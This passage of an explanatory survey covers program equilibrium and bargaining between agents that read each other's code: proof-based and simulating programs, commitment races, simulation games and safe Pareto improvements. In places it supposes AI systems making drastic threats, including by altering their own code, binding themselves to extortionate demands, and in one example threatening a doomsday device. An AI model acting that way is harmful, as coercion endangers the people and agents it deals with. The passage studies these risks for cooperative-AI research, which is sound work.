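Two copies of this program get nothing if their searches are long enough, even though the program looks friendlier because it gives the other side the benefit of the doubt. Let P now be "both programs demand 100". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other demands more than 50, and so demands 100. The axioms therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true", and by Löb's theorem they prove P.

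Whichever prediction the programs try to prove comes true. Critch and colleagues conclude that before two organisations open their inner workings to each other, each should adopt a policy of cooperating when it has good evidence that the other will. Otherwise, if they have been cooperating only because neither understood the other well enough to predict a betrayal, they could fall out once they can inspect each other.

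Critch and colleagues also describe a program that tries to prove a weaker statement. In bargaining terms, it demands 50 if it can prove "if I demand 50, you demand at most 50". When two copies of the program meet, this is easy to prove without Löb's theorem, because both copies make the same demand. If their code differs only in spacing, the proof is only slightly longer.

None of these programs takes advantage of an opponent that asks for too little. If B's program demands 30 from everyone, A's proving program demands 50 and leaves 20 points unclaimed. Barasz and colleagues consider the corresponding behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma a serious flaw. They designed PrudentBot to cooperate only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

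Oesterheld is less sure that restraint is a flaw when the other program's author is acting strategically. Suppose B's owner tosses a coin to choose between two programs. The first demands 30 from everyone. The second checks what A's program would demand from the first, then demands 50 if that amount is 50 or less and 100 if it is more. If A's program takes 70 whenever it can, it gets 70 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 35. A program that demands only 50 from either gets 50 every time.

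### Running the other program

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. A program could run its opponent, demand 50 if the opponent demands 50 or less, and demand 100 otherwise. This method works when only one side uses it. If both do, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither produces a demand.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by giving the program a small chance of cooperating without looking. A bargaining version could be written as follows:

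```
with probability 5%:
    demand 50
otherwise:
    run the other program against me
    if it demands at most 50:
        demand 50
    if it demands more:
        demand 100
```

Suppose A and B each use a copy of this program. A's copy has a 5% chance of demanding 50 at once. Otherwise it runs B's copy, which also has a 5% chance of demanding 50 at once and otherwise runs A's copy again. Eventually one of these runs demands 50 without starting another. The copy that started that run gets 50 as the result and demands 50 too, as does each earlier copy, back to the original program.

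If each program has a chance s of stopping, the average number of nested runs is (1 − s)/s. When s is 5%, the average is 19, or 20 counting the original program. About one chain in a hundred involves more than 90 programs.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for games with many rounds. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The simulating program works similarly, but its earlier rounds take place only inside the simulation.

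The chance of stopping, s, can cost a simulating program money in the prisoner's dilemma. If s is 5%, then 5% of the time the program gives $3 to a player that always keeps its dollar. That player averages $1.15, still far less than the $3 it would get by cooperating. In general, always keeping brings 1 + 3s dollars, so cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as s is no more than two thirds. A smaller s gives away less but needs more nested runs. The bargaining version doesn't face this trade-off because it never demands less than 50, so it has nothing to give away.

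Filan thinks the nested runs are wasteful, since they repeat the same exchange many times to reach a predictable answer. Oesterheld agrees and suggests a program could first analyse the other program's code for shortcuts. If it recognises another simulating program, it can draw the length of the chain at random, or conclude directly that every run will end in a demand for 50.

Adding a third party causes a more serious problem, because each program has to run two others. With a 5% chance of stopping, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below 0.05 and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. It then runs the other programs with a shortened list, which places them in one of those earlier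 rounds. This ensures that every chain of simulations ends, and it lets a program check several earlier rounds to find which one of the programs stopped cooperating first.

### How fragile is each method?

| | Matching | Proving | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule in different words | Impasse | Agreement, if the search is long enough | Agreement |
| Opponent too complex to analyse | Agreement only with an exact copy | Probably an impasse | Agreement, if the opponent demands 50 or less when run |
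| Main requirement | The owners agree on an exact text | Code that is easy to reason about | Repeated runs and a source of chance |

Matching is the most fragile method because it fails when programs differ in ways that don't affect their behaviour. Proving is difficult when a program is hard to understand. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A proving program will then demand 100 even from a network that would have settled for 50. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it rewards owners for writing code that others can check.

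Proof searches can also be slow. The time needed to try every possible text in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order. A program that tries the known proof first would finish almost immediately, and practical programs could use similar shortcuts. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but wonders how many real programs anyone can prove things about. Filan thinks of the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs, though he isn't sure that something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs.

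Simulation works on programs that nobody understands, as long as they can be run, so Cooper and colleagues consider it more practical than proof. Simulation also treats any two programs the same if they behave alike.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that proving and simulating programs cooperate with each other, while the matching program cooperates with neither. The argument carries over to the bargaining versions. The proving program demands 50 if it finds a proof that the simulating program demands at most 50. The simulating program then either demands 50 by chance or simulates the proving program and copies its demand of 50. So if the proof exists, the simulating program does demand at most 50, and Löb's theorem again guarantees that the proof exists.

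PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to join them. A simulating program cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time, so PrudentBot can't prove that the program always defects against one. Oesterheld has PrudentBot accept a high probability of defection instead.

Researchers call the proving and simulating programs "robust", but Oesterheld says the word has no formal definition in this work. It isn't clear, for example, how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. The question matters more in bargaining, where the other side's program may cooperate, but on terms that slightly favour its owner.

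### What programs can sustain

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium, named after a similar, older result about repeated games. A pair of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it with some choice of actions, which they may randomize independently, and each player must get at least as much as it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The theorem leaves out programs that might never stop running.

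Matching programs show why readable code is enough to make a commitment credible. Both owners submit the same program, which carries out the chosen outcome if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise minimizes the other side's payoff. An owner who submits a different program can get no more than the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever the other side did. No equilibrium can give an owner less than that amount, since the owner could always submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays the strategy that guarantees it.

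In the running example, neither side can guarantee itself more than 0 points on its own, because the other can always demand 100. Any division that gives neither side a negative number of points is therefore possible. If A's impasse payoff is 20, A must get at least 20, but nothing else changes.

When two owners are only dividing points, the theorem adds only equilibria that waste some of them, since every full division is already an equilibrium of the ordinary demand game. Suppose there are 100 points, and both owners submit a program that demands 30 when it faces an exact copy of itself and 100 when it faces anything else. Each owner gets 30, and 40 points go unclaimed. In the ordinary demand game, either owner could claim 70 instead, but here an owner who tried that would face a demand for 100 and get nothing.

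Readable code does more good when the parties also have to create what they divide, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Without readable code, the only equilibrium gives each player $1. With it, they can get $3 each, but they can also reach much less equal outcomes, so they have to bargain over how to share the benefits of cooperation. If one player always gives and the other gives only 60% of the time, they average $1.80 and $3.40, which are both better than $1. The first player would accept even less, because it still averages at least $1 as long as the other gives at least a third of the time.

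Cooper and colleagues prove that simulating programs can sustain every outcome that gives each party strictly more than it can secure alone, provided the programs share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, they can't sustain some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Conditional commitments without code

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) explain how pledges such as "I will settle for 50 if you will" can fail to determine a single outcome. Suppose two shops each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one player promises to match the other, and the other promises to do the opposite,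 no pair of actions keeps both promises.

Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its eventual action. Each shop's advertisement must set a definite price for each advertisement the other shop might publish. "Our price is $500, but we will match any lower posted price" does this because it responds to the price printed in the other advertisement.

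Such a commitment doesn't have to be a program. In another example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and the lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate and neither spouse gains by switching. Anyone may also choose an action without making a commitment.

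Their folk theorem covers some outcomes that Tennenholtz's doesn't, because it lets the two sides use a joint lottery. Suppose two people want an item they can't divide. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. If they toss separate coins to decide, they average 1.25 each, the best equal result that separate random choices can produce.

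Kalai and colleagues solve this with a contract under which each person submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. The first person gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. Whatever the other does, either person can make the lottery fair by choosing a number at random, and both then average 2.5.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, which Kalai and colleagues think will probably happen if the two can talk first. But if the contracts contain different prices, the buyer and seller still have to bargain over the price when they choose which one to sign.

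### Perfect reading and no agreement

The same difficulty arises with programs. Suppose A's owner writes a program that holds out for 60, and B's owner writes one that holds out for 50:

| | Demands its target if it can prove that | Otherwise demands |
|---|---|---|
| A's program, target 60 | B's program demands at most 40 | 100 |
| B's program, target 50 | A's program demands at most 50 | 100 |

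A's program never demands less than 60 and B's never demands less than 50, so neither can find the proof it needs about the other. Both demand 100 and get nothing. Simulating each other doesn't help, because their demands always add up to at least 110. Matching also fails, because the two programs' texts differ.

These two programs fail to agree even though each can verify that the other will hold out, whereas people sometimes fail because each doubts it. Longer searches or more accurate simulations would not help, because neither program has misunderstood the other.

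Transparency therefore makes every division credible without selecting one. The folk theorem does not favour an even split over 60–40 or 99–1. Two owners who expect different divisions can each write a program that belongs to some equilibrium, yet get nothing when those programs are paired.

B's owner would have preferred 40 points to none, and could have written a program that accepts 40 when it reads a firm demand for 60. But if A's owner expects such a program, they have good reason to demand more than 60.

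## Does readable code reward whoever commits first?

Suppose B's program reads A's demand and takes whatever is left. If A's owner knows this, they can submit the single line "demand 99", and B gets 1 point. B would have done better with a program that demands 60 whatever it reads, if A's owner learned of it in time to adapt. The same reasoning applies to A, so each owner has a reason to fix a high demand without looking at the other's program. If both do, neither gets anything.

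In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which judge actions only by their expected results and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat because, once the threat exists, it expects a better result from giving in than from fighting. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. When two such agents bargain, the one that commits first can dictate the terms.

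The agent that commits "first" is the one whose commitment the other adapts to, even if it commits later in time. Suppose B works out on Monday that A will bind itself to 70 on Friday, and so commits to 30. A is first in this sense, because B adapted to what it knew A would do.

The longer agent B studies agent A's code, the more likely B is to discover a commitment that it will then give in to. B can avoid this by binding itself early, before it has worked out which terms make sense. Both agents would benefit if they both learned more before committing, but each gains by binding itself sooner.

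Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Both solutions are 50–50 when each side can use all 100 points. If A can use at most 60, the Nash solution is still 50–50, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, which is 62.5% of each side's maximum. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 112.5 and both get nothing, although each believes it is only resisting a bully.

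Kokotajlo described these as strong claims that he held weakly, and he wasn't certain that the problem was big. He supported them with reasoning and a few anecdotes, not with a formal model or an experiment.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the other side will probably give way. If each agent can either bind itself to 70 or wait and adapt, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier population of obstinate and adaptive types, so binding earns more than waiting only if the other side's chance of binding is below 40%. The danger is that both agents underestimate this chance. If each puts it at 20%, each expects 56 points from binding and 46 from waiting, so both bind and get zero.

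Reputation must also matter less than the immediate gain. Kokotajlo accepts that it usually matters more among people, since handing over lunch money to a bully invites more bullying. He suggests AI systems might differ because they could commit to drastic threats by altering their own code, others could find those threats easier to believe, and some systems might be hard to retaliate against. Readable code does make threats easier to believe, at least when the code on display is the code that runs. His other two reasons are conjectures about systems that don't exist yet. Concern for the future also doesn't always make agents greedy, since in Pei's model of repeated bargaining it could lead players to insist on half.

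Finally, binding early must be worth the loss of flexibility. People can break an oath if it turns out badly, so an agent that can't break its commitments should be more reluctant to make them. Kokotajlo agrees that agents will weigh this loss, but he still expects them to bind too early, because an agent that binds early gains an advantage while the other side bears part of the added risk of conflict.

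The Jena experiment doesn't settle these points, because the students' moderate claims may have reflected a concern for fairness.

### When reading puts the reader second

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. They assume that the simulating player then chooses whatever is best for itself. They prove that if somebody subsidises the simulation, the simulating player always uses it, and the simulated player in effect commits first.

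The following game shows how this can hurt the reader. Each cell lists the reader's payoff first.

| Reader's choice | Other side plays Left | Other side plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other side plays Left because Left gives it a higher payoff whatever the reader does. The reader replies with Down, so the reader gets 2 and the other side gets 1. But if the other side knows that the reader will simulate it, it plays Right. The reader's best reply is then Up, which gives the reader 1 and the other side 2. The reader is worse off even though simulating is voluntary and may not directly reduce its payoff.

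The same applies to contests such as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver is sure to simulate the other, the simulated driver can safely plan to go straight. Subsidised simulation therefore removes the equilibrium in which the simulated driver swerves and the one in which both drivers choose at random and sometimes crash. The simulating driver may even benefit if both would otherwise have chosen at random.

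Simulation helps both sides when the only obstacle to a deal is that the reader doesn't trust the other side. In one example, an investor can let a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it betrays her, she loses everything and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, she doesn't invest. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company programs it to betray her 7% of the time. She simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

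Some betrayal has to remain, because if the system never betrayed her, she would stop checking. The old equilibrium without trust also remains. In games like this one, a visible commitment by the simulated side would leave both sides better off than any ordinary equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every such game, apart from some with ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides if running it takes little enough off the simulator's payoff. Dividing 100 points isn't such a game, since every point one side gains from a commitment comes from the other.

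Simulation can also harm both sides. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them would then protect its earnings with a password. If the other partner can easily simulate the one with the password, it can learn the password and take the money. The partner with the password foresees this and refuses the project.

Much depends on whether the agent reading the code can predict its random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a reader that learns only the odds. In its version of the investment game, cooperation earns each side 20, betrayal moves 100 from the investor to the manager, and simulating the manager's robot costs the investor 2. A manager whose robot always cooperates could lower its cooperation rate to 99%, because an investor who has already paid to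 simulate it would still trust it. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83%, where trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. She then can't recover the 2 she spent, so she stops simulating, and without simulation she doesn't trust the robot.

The manager is like a proposer in an ultimatum game who leaves the responder almost nothing. That ruins the deal here because the investor must pay to learn the offer. She does better if she can also choose partial trust, which earns each side 10 if the robot cooperates and loses her only 25 if it doesn't. To keep her from choosing partial trust, the robot must cooperate about 88% of the time. Full trust is then worth nearly 6 to her on average, enough to cover the cost of simulation.

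All these proofs assume a reader that takes the best option left to it, a habit Kokotajlo calls cowardly. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. The proofs don't cover a reader that would reject a greedy demand even when doing so leaves it worse off.

### Refusing to reward an early commitment

B could adopt a policy of refusing every demand above 50. That removes A's reason to demand more, but if A has already bound itself to 60, B loses the 40 points it could have had. In reply to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a less wasteful policy, in which B accepts a demand above 50 just rarely enough that A would have done better on average by asking for half.

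| A's demand | Chance that B gives in | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| 70 | 71% | 49.7 | 21.3 |
| 99 | 50% | 49.5 | 0.5 |

A can't get around this policy by committing earlier, because B's response depends only on the size of the demand. An owner who knows the policy will have A demand 50. Kokotajlo agreed and said that such an agent isn't a consequentialist in his sense. He was less confident that the AI systems people actually build will reason this way.

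B's policy also needs a standard of fairness, and A's owner may have a different one. Suppose A's owner believes that A deserves 60 of the 100 points. They could write a program that demands all 100 from any opponent whose code sets its own fair share above 40. If B's owner expects this and adapts, they will set B's fair share at 40. But B's owner could use the same tactic to make A accept an even split. The owners are now racing to commit to a standard of fairness instead of a demand, and two programs with different standards can still end up with nothing.

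Another reply is that a good decision procedure makes early commitments unnecessary. An agent that uses updateless decision theory follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. When it reads that A has bound itself to demand 70, it considers whether a policy of refusing would have discouraged A from making that commitment. If so, it refuses, as though it had committed in advance, even though accepting would now get it 30 points and refusing gets it none. It can put off working out the policy until it needs one, when it may be able to reason better.

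The difficulty is deciding how much knowledge to set aside. If the agent keeps its knowledge that A's demand is fixed, its best policy is to give in, and A wins. If it sets aside too much, it may choose a policy that a better-informed agent would never pick. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

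Kokotajlo became more hopeful in later discussions, though the problem remained among his highest priorities. He pointed out that greedy commitments benefit an agent only if enough others give in. If many resist, a bully wastes resources on fights and may face an alliance against it. He also expected real agents to start out with some defences against exploitation, like those people have acquired through evolution and culture. An agent could delay thinking about what hostile rivals might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. Other participants doubted that AI systems would handle threats much better than people do if they learned how from people.

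Resisting exploitation doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. A rival may have bound itself to 70 because it expected most agents to yield. When it meets one that doesn't, it fights anyway, and both lose. The commitment may still have been a reasonable gamble at the time. Kokotajlo accepted that perhaps no simple decision theory handles all such cases well.

### Before and after the programs are known

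The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent severe conflicts between AI systems, wrote in an April 2026 agenda that credible commitments could aid cooperation but could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's model, which the group published that June, describes how this could happen. Unlike Tennenholtz's program game, the model does not assume that the agents choose their programs simultaneously.

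The model divides an interaction at a time T, when each side first knows which single program the other has committed to. DiGiovanni later clarified that T arrives once both agents have chosen their programs and checked each other's, and needn't be a deadline. After T, the programs report their demands and what each side will do if they can't agree. They either settle on compatible demands or carry out those plans, which may include fighting.

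Before T, an agent can prepare, learn about the other's commitments or commit itself. It can commit partially instead of choosing a complete program at once. For example, it could hand the negotiation to a successor trained to follow a certain decision theory. It could also publish rules that require it to treat both sides impartially, and let others audit them. A could bind itself now to "never accept less than 40" and leave the rest open until it knows more. A gives up less by committing early in this way, although it may regret even the part it has fixed.

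An agent can also block itself from learning of the other's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a program that demands 50 but can't yet prove that it will, and B is considering committing to demand 80. If A will see this commitment and adapt, B gets 80. But if B can see that A has blocked itself from learning of the commitment, B knows it can't influence A's choice. Demanding 80 would then get B nothing, so B does better demanding 50. In Chicken, this is like wearing a blindfold so that the other driver has no reason to throw away the steering wheel.

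Closing its channel helps A only if B notices in time, however. If B binds itself to 80 before it learns that A has closed its channel, both get nothing. If B closes its own channel too, they are back in the demand game. DiGiovanni also leaves out several influences that could change these incentives. His agents have no private information and make only fully credible commitments, and because only two agents interact, the model does not explicitly include reputation.

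### Why not look first?

Even if B can read A's program before choosing its own, it might do better not to, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. A's program could demand 50 points if B chose without looking and 80 if B looked first. A's owner has a reason to write such a program, because an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt. Looking then gets B 20 points for certain. Demanding 50 without looking gets B either 50 or nothing, which is better on average if the chance of a compatible demand is above 40%.

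B's owner might instead let the program adapt, for example by demanding 50 at first but accepting less if the demands clash. A's program can read that instruction and demand more because of it, so B's owner may leave it out and accept some risk of an impasse.

DiGiovanni's sample program, which demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in and otherwise holds out for half, illustrates this. Assume that it asks for exactly 50 when it finds no proof, and that A uses it against different programs:

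| B's program | Proof that B would give in? | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever A leaves | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Demands 50, but gives way if the demands clash | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Always demands 50 | No | 50 | 50 |
| Always demands 70 | No | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of A's program | No | 50 | 50 |

B loses 50 points because it is willing to give way, even though A's program would have settled for half. If B had set a minimum of 30, A's program couldn't have proved that B would accept zero, and they would have split evenly. But a more refined version of it could look for B's minimum and demand 70.

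A gives up 30 points by refusing to adapt to the program fixed at 70. The refusal helps A only if B's owner anticipates it and chooses a lower demand. Once B has committed without reading A's code, the refusal comes too late to change B's demand.

When two copies meet, each searches for a proof that the other would accept 0. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, neither can find one, because each copy either demands 100 or refuses anything below 50. Löb's theorem doesn't produce a self-fulfilling proof here, because if each copy found a proof that the other would give in, both would demand 100 instead of giving in. Without a proof, the copies split evenly. If the owners had both set the minimum at 60, the copies would have reached an impasse.

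Against A's program, B gains nothing by binding itself before A does. B gets 50 by refusing to give way and asking for no more than half. An early demand for 70 succeeds only against a program that adapts, so B's owner has to judge whether A is likely to use one. Demanding 50 is better than demanding 70 if the owner thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that A's program won't accept less than half.

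Game theorists who predict a Nash equilibrium assume that each player has accurate beliefs about what the other will do. DiGiovanni doubts that this assumption suits bargaining between AI systems, since an agent may have a reason to avoid learning about the other before it commits. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if the earlier stakes were lower. Two agents that follow the same decision theory could still model the problem differently or rely on different evidence, so neither can safely assume that the other will choose as it would.

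DiGiovanni also warns against taking the idea of moving first too literally. An agent that avoids learning the other's demands needn't ignore all other information. It might still consider an offer of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how the two bargain that leaves neither worse off. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies built on such offers.

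## Can agents that read each other's code avoid incompatible demands?

Two programs that insist on 60 and 50 of the 100 points reach an impasse even though each has read the other correctly. Bargaining can also fail because one side lacks information that isn't in the other's code. If A doesn't know how well B would do in a fight, it may offer too little, and B will fight even though both would have preferred a larger offer. More information could prevent this second kind of failure, but B may have good reason to withhold it.

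Researchers have proposed that two sides whose demands may clash keep their demands but agree to make a clash less harmful. For cases where one side has private information, they have proposed programs that reveal it only to programs that won't exploit it.

### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in a 2022 paper about people who send representatives to play a game for them. These people can't assign probabilities to how their representatives will play. But they can sometimes change their representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, whatever the representatives would have done.

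*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties whose delegates would go to war over a territory. The parties could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as a war would, and both sides would avoid the damage of a war.

An ordinary compromise can be harder to agree on than the lottery. Suppose A and B each expect to get 70 points because the other will back down. Neither will then accept an even split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that each side has a reason to claim it expects this even if it doesn't. The lottery avoids this dispute because it only replaces a war, so it changes nothing if one side would have backed down.

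### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into a program game. Each owner takes the program they would otherwise have submitted, called the default program, and puts it inside a larger one:

```
if the other program doesn't renegotiate:
    run my default program against it
otherwise:
    work out what our two default programs would do to each other
    apply my rule to that result, and then the other program's rule
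        to the same result
    if both rules give the same outcome:
        do my part of that outcome
    otherwise:
        do what my default program would have done
```

A rule takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both sides. If the outcome is already efficient, the rule cannot improve it.

Suppose an impasse now means a fight that costs each side 20 points, so that both end up with −20. A's default program demands 60 and B's demands 50. Both owners have chosen the rule "if the demands add up to more than 100, both demand 0". The programs then proceed as follows:

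1. Each program reads the other and finds that it renegotiates.
2. Each works out that the default demands would be 60 and 50. These add up to 110, so there would be a fight.
3. Each applies both rules to this result, and both rules give demands of 0 and 0.
4. Both programs demand 0. Neither side gets any points, but they don't fight, so each is 20 points better off.

If B's default program had demanded 40, the demands would not have clashed at the second step, and the two sides would have split the points 60–40.

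The improved outcome can still be a conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two agents bargaining over which values to build into a powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands, but if the demands clash, each side tries to seize control without using a doomsday device. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

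### When would each side agree to renegotiate?

Owners might refuse to renegotiate even though it can only improve the final outcome. A's owner might fear that B's program would be tougher on a program that is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume each owner is certain that, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other's program will respond as it would have to the default program alone. The owners may otherwise believe almost anything about each other's programs, and their beliefs may be wrong.

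Under this assumption, A never loses by adding renegotiation to its program:

- If B's program doesn't renegotiate, both sides act as they would have anyway.
- If B's program renegotiates but its rule gives a different outcome, both sides again follow their default programs.
- If the two rules give the same outcome, A gets at least as much as it would have otherwise.

A's owner doesn't need to know how likely each case is. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an owner who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

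The second case is a serious limitation. If A's rule turns a clash into a 60–40 split and B's turns it into an even split, they fight as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. The two sides have to agree on which improvement to make, so they may face the same bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of outcomes that it would accept instead of the clash. The set can depend on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, a shared procedure picks an outcome that is efficient compared with the others in the overlap. Both programs must use the same procedure, but their owners have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can get the same result under any procedure by adjusting their sets.

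If the programs would otherwise fight, A can add to its set every outcome that gives B exactly 0 points and A anything from 0 to 100. B can add every outcome that gives A exactly 0 and B anything from 0 to 100. These additions share one outcome, in which both get 0, so the programs can always at least agree not to fight.

A's addition gives B no reason to hold out, because B could also get 0 by giving in to a demand for all 100 points. But if A's addition let B have 30 points, B could remove from its own set every outcome that gave it less than 30, and A might lose a better deal.

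The proof therefore needs a second condition on beliefs. Each owner must be certain that the other side won't respond to such an addition by withdrawing any outcomes, and that it will add nothing to its own set except some of the same outcomes. The shared procedure must also be consistent, which means that adding outcomes both sides like at least as much as the current choice never leads to a choice that is worse for either side. Under these conditions, an owner always expects to do at least as well with the additions as without them.

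The sets have to depend on the other program because an outcome that saves A from a fight with one program might replace a better outcome that A would have reached with another program. A can avoid this by adding the outcome only for programs where it would help.

### What the guarantee is worth

If both owners make these additions, each is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes. When they divide 100 points, the worst efficient division for A gives B everything, so A's guarantee is 0. B's guarantee is 0 for the same reason.

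This guarantee adds nothing if an impasse leaves each side with zero points, but it saves each side 20 points if an impasse leads to a fight in which both would lose 20.

The guarantee can be worth more in other bargains. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants, A and B, try to schedule a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, so there is no meeting and both owners get 0. The worst efficient outcome for each owner is the other's favourite slot, which is worth 1. The guarantee therefore gives each owner at least 1, which they could both get by meeting in the third slot.

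| Bargain | Impasse payoff for each side | Guaranteed payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points, no fight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 points, a fight costs each side 20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In each case, both sides do at least as well as they would have by giving in completely, but they may still fail to share what they were bargaining over.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible under their conditions. Suppose A's owner thinks B will probably accept any outcome that gives A up to 99 points, and will otherwise accept anything. A's best plan is then to concede only 1 point to B. If B's owner believes the same about A, B will also concede only 1 point. Each side then gets at most 1 point, and at least 98 go unclaimed.

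More rounds of renegotiation don't solve this, even if every round has to improve on the last, because the sides can spread their tiny concessions over all the rounds. The same argument works if each side concedes a tenth of a point or less. The owners are badly wrong about each other, but the two conditions allow such beliefs.

### Does a safety net encourage larger demands?

If a clash does less harm, an agent may take a greater risk of causing one. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to be less careful. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B will demand 30 and a 25% chance that B will demand 50. A can demand 50, which is compatible with either demand, or 70, which leads to a clash if B demands 50.

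| A's demand | A's average if a clash costs 20 | A's average if a clash leads to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Without renegotiation, A demands 50. If A expects B to renegotiate, A demands 70. If B then demands 50, B gets nothing, although it would have got 50 if A had not expected renegotiation.

A more generous rule would make this worse. If both programs agreed to an even split whenever their demands clashed, A could demand 99 by default. It would get 99 from any opponent that gave way and still get 50 from one that renegotiated.

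B might therefore agree to take part only if doing so doesn't raise A's demand. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires A's demand to be the same as if B hadn't taken part. A's demand of 70 meets this version if the owners choose their programs at the same time, since A's program then demands 70 whatever B's program is. Foreknowledge independence requires A's demand to be the same as if A had known in advance that B wouldn't take part. A's demand of 70 fails this version, because A would have demanded only 50 if it had known that.

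In the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues, the first condition is enough if their assumptions about beliefs hold. DiGiovanni says it is an open question whether real agents would also need the second.

DiGiovanni also questions some of the model's assumptions. For fear of being exploited, an agent may avoid studying another's code in detail and check only whether the other is willing to use safe Pareto improvements. It might then refuse to use them itself and demand more from any agent that is willing. The published program also offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in the same way, so an opponent has little to lose by asking for more during renegotiation. DiGiovanni thinks attaching conditions to the offer would solve this, but he hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

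The model also assumes that the owners choose their programs simultaneously, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different code. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choice, though he wants to check this more carefully. If agents can bind themselves early and announce it, they may have incentives that the model leaves out.

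### Keeping the incentives exactly the same

Renegotiation encourages larger demands because it raises the payoff from incompatible demands and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) and a 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a method that preserves all the incentives. The parties play a "token game", in which they choose symbols instead of real actions. They have already committed to what they will actually do for each combination of symbols.

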